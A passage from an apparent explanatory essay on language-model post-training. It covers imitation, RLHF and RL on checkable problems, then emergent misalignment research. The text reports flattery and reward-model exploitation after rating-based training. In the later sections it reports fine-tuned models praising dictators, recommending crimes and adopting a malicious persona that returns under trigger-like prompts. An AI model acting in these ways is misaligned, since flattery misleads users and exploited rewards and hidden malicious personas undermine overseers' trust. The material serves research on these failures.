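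In terms of the writer mixture, a small amount of fine-tuning can change which persona a model writes as, but it can't supply everything that persona would know. The conversations were roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. They taught the models to sound like ChatGPT on all subjects but contained only a few facts about each. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that some of the drop in scores may also come from the difference between chat and the test format.

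Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When the researchers trained models on about 6,000 trivia questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, accuracy on a similar test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's own. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied imitation to reasoning. It fine-tuned small open models on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model and reported large gains in mathematics and programming. A worked solution gives the smaller model a method it can follow, while an answer alone may depend on knowledge the model lacks.

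### Demonstrators who know more than the model

A demonstration can be entirely correct and still teach a model to make things up. Stiennon and colleagues found a clear case when they tested their models on news articles. The standard summaries were the highlights published on news sites, but labellers preferred summaries that just copied the article's first three sentences. In 20 of the 143 comparisons the researchers examined, labellers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 10 of those 20, the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

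The journalists, like the restaurant reviewer who had tasted the soup, presumably had information that the model doesn't have. A model trained on their highlights therefore learns to add facts it has no source for.

John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, has made the same argument about answering questions. Suppose a contractor correctly answers 100 questions about minor historical figures, and the model learned only 60 of the answers in pretraining. The other 40 demonstrations train it to give a definite name and date when it hasn't learned them. If the contractor instead writes "I don't know" for questions the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold answers it has learned. To avoid both errors, the contractor would have to know which answers the model learned in pretraining, and these differ from one model to the next.

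Once the model invents a claim, that claim becomes part of the context, and the model adds further details, as someone who had looked the fact up would. Ortega and colleagues analysed such errors in 2021 and called them delusions. In their account, the model wrongly treats its own output as evidence about the world. Unlike a demonstrator's statement, the model's output is not evidence of knowledge.

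A reward scores the model's own answers, so it can depend on what the model has learned. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Training on this reward would therefore teach a model to answer when it is likely enough to be right and to say "I don't know" otherwise, provided its internal state contains some sign of how reliable the answer is.

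This remedy requires someone to check the answers. A rater who can't tell a true date from an invented one will probably prefer either to "I don't know". Ouyang and colleagues report that, on tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These answers are the easiest to check because the raters had the text in front of them. Also, since GPT-3 is the base model, the comparison doesn't show whether ratings reduced invention more than demonstrations did.

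### Flattery, exploited reward models and narrower output

A model trained on ratings learns to produce what its raters like, including answers they should not have rewarded. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. They attribute the second fault to a shortage of prompts with false premises, though accepting a user's premise is also an easy way to please the user.

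Flattery has remained a problem in much newer systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, because the update had made the model too agreeable. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Ordinary users are even less likely than paid labellers to check whether an answer is true, and they are judging answers about their own ideas.

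The reward model adds errors of its own, which reinforcement learning trains the language model to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with progressively weaker penalties, using an earlier version of their reward model. People liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The final reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76% of the time.

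The reweighting formula shows why the penalty matters so much. A reward model may score a strange text too highly if its training data included nothing like it. Suppose it mistakenly gives one such text a point more than any sensible answer, and the starting model would write that text once in 100 million attempts. The text remains too rare for anyone to notice with β at 0.5, but makes up 83% of the output with β at 0.05.

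A weak penalty also lets slight preferences make the output nearly uniform. If 55% of labellers prefer one style to another that was equally common at the start, the reward difference is log(55/45), or about 0.2. The preferred style then makes up 60% of the output when β is 0.5, and 98% when β is 0.05. A style preferred by a small majority of 40 contractors can become almost the only one that millions of users see.

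Cao and colleagues found a loss of variety in large instruction-tuned models, which fits this prediction, though their comparison can't separate the effect of ratings from that of demonstrations. Narrow output matters less to someone who wants one good answer than to someone who wants ten ideas or a realistic simulation of a crowd. It also makes further training on ratings harder, because raters learn little from comparing nearly identical answers.

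Some of the narrowing begins during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before anyone rates the model's answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on fixed sets of demonstrations and found that larger models gave better but more similar answers. They then tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that the demonstrators seem to be pursuing and accounts for how each token affects the rest of the answer. On the same data, this method performed as well as ordinary imitation or slightly better, and its output was more varied.

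Training on ratings can also damage skills that the raters never test. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and at translating French into English, among other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the reading scores.

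## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Human raters are slow, and they sometimes reward answers that only look right. Software can instead check a model's work on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs that come with tests. Developers can let a model attempt each problem many times and then train it on the attempts that succeeded. The model still starts from what it learned by imitation, but the reward no longer depends on what any writer would have said.

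### Learning from sampled attempts

In the simplest version, an answer earns 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it isn't. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and the software scores each one against the others:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 1 answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an A of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If 12 are right, each right answer gets only 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. Like training on ratings, the method therefore works only if the starting model sometimes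 succeeds.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test of this method on its own. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, skipping fine-tuning on human demonstrations because they suspected that copying human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They argue that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model would benefit from learning.

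The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers put each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The researchers avoided using a reward model for these problems because they had seen language models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

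On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model also came to write much longer solutions, of hundreds or thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the late change. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

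Guo and colleagues' description of this as reasoning that developed without human examples is true of the reinforcement learning but not of the model as a whole. In an appendix, they write that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably imitated other AI systems too.

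For the later model R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of worked solutions in a conversational style. With imitation alone, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because the reward didn't depend on readability. The researchers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

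### Rare worked answers to a parity problem

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how such training can succeed where prediction fails. It uses a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, known as the parity. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the answer is −1.

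In the training text, a share p of the answers are long and give the running product after each number, here 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. The rest are short and give only the final product. All the answers are correct, so every demonstrator is an expert, but the model can learn only from the long ones. Each step of a long answer multiplies the last result by the next number. A short answer requires computing the whole product in a single step, and researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn that.

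In the main experiment, d was 50 and a quarter of the training answers were long. Small transformers learned the long answers from next-token prediction and gave them a quarter of the time. Otherwise they gave a short answer, which was right half the time. At temperature 1 their accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Under greedy decoding it was about 50%, even after more than ten million training examples.

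A lower temperature made these models worse, unlike the chess models. The first number is enough to show why. A long answer always begins with the first number in the list, and a short answer begins with it half the time by chance, so it is the most likely first token for any p. Once the model has written it, the probability of continuing is

2p / (1 + p),

and the probability of stopping is (1 − p) / (1 + p). With p at 25%, these are 40% and 60%, so greedy decoding stops and gives the first number as the answer. It continues only if p is above one third, and the transformers switched from guessing to perfect accuracy at about the same point.

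Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. Suppose the model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The program keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the new share of long answers is also 2p / (1 + p), and the odds of a long answer double in every round. A share of 5% grows to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. After those four rounds, greedy decoding writes out the working and gets every answer right. Reaching that point takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%, and 19 from a share of one in a million.

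Training with a checker shifts the mixture towards writers whose method the model can follow. Rewarding correct answers is enough to favour good working, because answers with working are right more often. Any reward reweights the mixture this way, and repeating the process turns a small minority of writers into the majority.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model made of linear predictors. Their first theorem is that such a model, trained on next-token prediction, gives long, correct answers at about the rate p, and that greedy decoding does no better than chance when p is below one third. Their second is that greedy decoding then becomes perfect after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The total training stays manageable as the list grows, provided that long answers do not become exponentially rare. Each round needs enough samples to include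 some long answers, which alone takes millions of samples if only one answer in a million is long.

The theorem assumes a reward that checks the entire answer. In the experiments with transformers, checking only the final product usually worked too, though one of the three algorithms became unstable at high temperatures. Reinforcement learning could also fail if it started too early, with the models writing longer answers without having learned to do each step correctly.

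### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is unusual because a small network could in principle compute it in one step. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore tried the same mixture on multiplication. Models trained on examples of five-digit multiplication, a quarter of which included the working, got almost nothing right under greedy decoding, but reinforcement learning then improved them rapidly. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, next-token prediction did not teach the models to multiply by writing out the working in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning could not make them use that method more often.

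They also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, keeping the working in only 5% of the solutions. With further fine-tuning, accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on solutions that all included working. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass through the data. The model's answers were mostly short at first, but increasingly resembled the 5% of solutions that included working.

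The results match the theory well up to this point, but the model then kept improving beyond the fully worked baseline, and its solutions stopped resembling those in the fine-tuning set. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining. If so, worked solutions were less rare for Llama than the 5% suggests. The results for instruction-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on the harder MATH problems are even less clear. When fewer solutions showed working, the models started from lower scores and gained more from reinforcement learning, but Tsilivis and colleagues think Meta had already trained them heavily on MATH.

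### Solving a problem at least once in k attempts

If reinforcement learning only amplifies answers that the base model already gives, then the base model should find the same answers when it has enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a program draws n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

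pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 right answers out of 16, for example, pass@4 is 45%.

A model can solve far fewer problems than another when each gets one attempt per problem, but more when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve about 2% of the set and the trained model 54%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve about 99% and the trained model 60%.

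The next table shows some of Yue and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
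| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the share of new problems the model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved within 256 attempts by five percentage points. Yue and colleagues found similar reversals with other models, in programming and in problems with images. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. They conclude that current training methods help a model find its existing solutions more reliably but add no new ones, and narrow the range of problems it can solve.

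The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence that base models catch up. After 150 training steps, the trained model was still one point ahead at 256 attempts on the easier MATH500 set, and it fell behind only with longer training. In one range of programming problems, the trained model solved a problem that its starting model did not. That starting model and the one used for problems with images had already been instruction-tuned, so those comparisons do not involve base models.

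By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Imitation can teach a model solutions it would not have found itself, while reinforcement learning has to start from solutions the model samples.

### Right answers from wrong working

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky answer, and luck matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model that guesses may do better than that by favouring likely-looking numbers.

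To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, after they set aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6. They also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answers without working them out, and the base model still caught up with the trained model on the remaining 18. Results were similar on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

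Even so, one of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model uses a valid equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The solution does show that the model can find the method. But a grader who looked only at the answer would give it the same credit as a solution without errors, and it would earn the same reward in reinforcement learning.

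A stricter measure would count an attempt only if its working is also valid. This could change which model scores higher at large k. Suppose a base model gets the right answer to a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, but only a tenth of those correct attempts have valid working. Its pass@256 is 99% by the ordinary measure and 40% by the strict one. The hand checks suggest that most problems don't have such a large gap, but they cover only a few dozen problems.

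### Sampling whole solutions from the base model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) reasoned that if reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on solutions that were already likely, better sampling should produce the same gains with no training. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives what is called the power distribution. Later tests of the method use α = 4.

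Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete solution with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three with a probability of 20% each. B is the more likely opening, at 60%, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely still. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A, the start of the most probable complete solution.

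No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du sample approximately. Their program writes part of a solution, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the old version or the new one, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats this many times before writing the next part.

They report that the method nearly matches GRPO on MATH500, beats it on the programming problems in HumanEval, and keeps more variety across repeated attempts. It uses no checker, so, like greedy decoding, it can't correct an error that many writers share.

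### The dispute in 2026

A year later, the claim that sampling can replace training looks weaker. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations using one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version of it trained with GRPO. Both models could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while a variant of power sampling scored 9.8%. The sampler had trouble with long solutions, and in tests on the AIME it raised the share of answers that never reached a result from 12% to 22%. It might do better with different models and a longer limit, so these results do not refute Karan and Du's own, but they do show that the method is not a general substitute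 for reinforcement learning.

The same paper has better evidence for a modified version of the selection view. Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran both models side by side and let the base model write the answers, inserting the trained model's choice only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's.

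The first inserted word was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, then letting it generate the rest on its own, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. This resembles conditioning in the writer mixture, since one opening word can make the base model continue in the style of long, exploratory solutions. The word worked better than most expert labels, though a prompt writer would probably never have thought of it.

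The rest of the gain depended on the trained model's later choices. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either. So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution, but it relies on the trained model to choose the token at some 250 points in a typical answer. Whether that help counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, though we would not say that a student who needed it that often had mastered the subject.

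The mixed method also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model (67.5% compared with 61.4%). Much of the loss of variety after training therefore seems avoidable, although running two models at once takes too much compute for ordinary use.

Other researchers still disagree about whether such training gives a model new reasoning abilities. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du, describes a growing body of evidence that the training only concentrates a model on reasoning it already had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

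### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, is the main earlier case that reinforcement learning can add ability. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the penalty's reference model so that the penalty would not keep the new model close to its original behaviour. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and some mathematics tasks showed the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

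A model may fail every attempt at a problem it can sometimes solve. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time. ProRL also started with a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to a model trained on human text alone.

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to detect. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. Training on the long problem from the start would fail because there would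 be almost no successes to reward, but the base model would solve a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts, which is a reason to use a curriculum that starts with short problems.

Such training still can't amplify a step that the base model never tries. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that plain behavioural cloning can leave out actions the demonstrator sometimes takes, because they happen to be missing from the training data. If a demonstrator makes a crucial move 5% of the time in some situation, and the data covers that situation 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the move never appears. A program that copies the observed frequencies will then never make it, so later reinforcement learning can't discover that it works.

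The proposed remedy is to train the program to be less certain where it has seen few demonstrations, so that it tries a wider range of actions there and copies the demonstrator closely elsewhere. In robot experiments, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the initial program worse. A language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has much the same effect. The theory therefore gives another reason to keep unusual but correct methods in the pretraining text, even if few people use them.

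### Results beyond the human demonstrators

Reinforcement learning has already taken models past most of the people whose work they learned from. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero beat the average human competitor on the AIME, and that R1 did better than 96.3% of participants on the programming site Codeforces. People with doctorates and web access did better than R1 on a set of graduate science questions. These comparisons show models outperforming the typical demonstrator, but not the best ones. The researchers admit that reworded versions of older test problems may have been in the training text.

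Research mathematics is a more direct test, because the answer to an open problem cannot be in the training text. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the algebra.

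This is good evidence that human text does not limit what a model can help find. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because AlphaEvolve searched by proposing and testing solutions, without retraining its models on what they found. A new result can also combine steps that are each familiar from published work, as in the 20-step problem. To measure how much reinforcement learning added, researchers would need to give the base model the same problem, checker and number of attempts.

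Claims about new mathematics also differ in how well anyone has verified them. A proof that a program such as Lean has checked line by line is very secure, as long as the formal statement matches the claimed result. A proof in ordinary prose is less secure until independent mathematicians have read it, and a developer's announcement without a published proof is very weak evidence. A model trained only to reach right final answers may be especially prone to producing convincing arguments with gaps, because its training did not penalize a gap when the final answer was right.

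## Fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a language model's inferences about the writer still matter after post-training has given it a default character, the Assistant. When researchers train an assistant on one narrow kind of bad answer, its behaviour on unrelated subjects can change too, as if a different sort of person were now writing.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

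In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. In one example, the user is building a health app, and the code in the answer reads patients' insurance details with a Python module whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The user didn't ask for the flaw, and the answer doesn't mention it.

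The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Some of these answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance, so the rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

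Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but had users request it for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it misaligned on 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme as ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

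Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so the model received a score for each answer but had no malicious text to imitate. Some of the resulting models referred in their written reasoning to a "bad boy" persona instead of ChatGPT.

### Training answers as evidence about the writer

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a proposal published by Anthropic, explains these results by asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular request. It predicts that training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that character. A security flaw the user didn't request is evidence that the programmer who wrote it is incompetent or unethical.

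The next table applies Bayes' rule to two flawed answers, starting from an assistant that is very probably well-meaning. The numbers are invented.

| Writer type | Weight at the start | Chance of a flaw, not requested | Weight after two flaws | Chance of a flaw, requested | Weight after two flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, follows instructions | 95% | 1% | 1.5% | 90% | 96.8% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 26.0% | 70% | 2.5% |
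| Sarcastic | 0.5% | 50% | 20.3% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 80% | 52.1% | 90% | 0.5% |

If nobody asked for the flaws, fine-tuning on insecure code raises the weight the model gives to a malicious writer about a hundredfold, and such a writer would be malicious in other areas too. The weights hardly change if the user did ask for the flaws, because a competent programmer following instructions would have written the same code.

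Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. After 6,000 flawed answers, the rule would leave almost no weight on the competent programmer, yet the fine-tuned models still answer most unrelated questions normally. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning.

Bayes' rule also doesn't explain why training doesn't produce a narrower character, such as a programmer who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. That character would fit the training answers equally well. It may be rarer in the pretraining text and may be harder to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites research in which the broadly misaligned solution was more stable than the narrow one and reached a lower loss.

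Another objection is that the explanation came after the results. One critic of the persona selection model argued that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better. The reply was that the training answers don't look like ordinary accidents, and that the theory only has to predict that fine-tuning increases malice, not that malice becomes more likely than carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of the training answers needlessly give every user of a computer full access to a file, although the critic pointed out that impatient programmers do this too.

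The table can represent this disagreement. If careless writers left a flaw 80% of the time, as often as malicious writers, they would have 85% of the weight after two unrequested flaws, but the weight on malicious writers would still rise from 0.5% to 11%. The theory therefore predicts an increase in malice, but it can't predict how large an increase without real figures for who writes such code.

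Another experiment is harder to explain both ways. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. The persona selection model also predicts that training on a narrow set of good behaviours should improve behaviour more broadly. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested this on a model without safety training. Fine-tuning it to respond safely to harassment and illegal requests also made it safer in categories outside the training data. Models fine-tuned on data meant to produce particular ethical characters varied in how well they matched those characters, so the prediction held better for general good behaviour than for specific personas.

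### Rewording the training prompt

If a training answer changes the Assistant's character through what it implies about the writer, developers can limit the damage by changing the request so that it explicitly asks for the bad answer, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which, unlike praise for real bullying, teaches acting rather than bullying.

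*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and left it out during testing. This almost completely removed the broad misalignment caused by three narrow datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A second 2025 paper with the same title tried the technique on two harmless traits, using training answers that were both playful and brief and training prompts that asked for brevity. When tested without that request, the model was almost as playful as one trained with neutral prompts but had learned almost none of the brevity.

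The behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset that makes a model identify as Hitler. Training with one inoculation prompt suppressed this in ordinary use, but when the test included that prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, compared with 31% for a model trained without inoculation. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only when the test prompt was very similar to it.

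This is partly what the persona account predicts, since the training taught the model what the Assistant does when it receives that instruction. But *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites cases where even prompts with apparently opposite meanings revived the behaviour. In its experiments, the prompts with the strongest effect produced internal states close to those produced by the training prompt, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. A prompt can therefore trigger the behaviour because the network represents it much like the training prompt, even if the prompt gives no reasonable evidence of a malicious writer.

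### Features shared with characters in pretraining text

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the change in GPT-4o's internal states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state into a few features from a large set. They trained it on states from GPT-4o as it processed some of its pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features.

They then ran GPT-4o on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they added each one to the internal state of the original model. Ten features stood out for causing misaligned answers without making the text incoherent.

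The strongest of these features, the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The hypothesis that the model is imitating a sarcastic writer therefore has some support from its internal states as well as from theory.

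The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment: in mixtures of good and bad health advice, it was already more active when 5% of the answers were bad, whereas the model became misaligned at 25%. The misalignment was easy to reverse. After a model had been trained on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

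Nadaf also tested one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had it read identical answers after descriptions of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal state differed. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses a distinction the model had already learned. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so they may represent the ability to give bad answers at all rather than a general persona.

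Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the best-known control. In his tests, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code framed as educational. In the first training step, however, the insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, as expected. The control may work only in larger models, or the effect in a model this small may be too weak for such ratings to detect.

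Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace the features back to human writing by searching a million web pages for text that activated them in four open models. They found many pages about villains, domination and coercion. Fine-tuning on these pages as answers to suitable questions did not produce coherent misalignment, even after light editing. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the pages, fine-tuning on them produced a rate of 10.4% in one model, with few incoherent answers. Answers based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in that model.

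So the subject matter contributes to the effect, but human text about villains was not enough to produce it. One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant, and that this requires text that reads like an assistant's answers. They can't rule out that something in machine-written phrasing is responsible instead.

Marks and colleagues cite broader evidence that the Assistant is built from characters in the pretraining text. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training. One group found a direction in assistants' internal states that represents how Assistant-like the model is being. They found the same direction in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Some features appear only after post-training, but in one study they made up less than 1%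 of the total. Marks and colleagues add that the reused features may be the easiest for current methods to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### Competence and character

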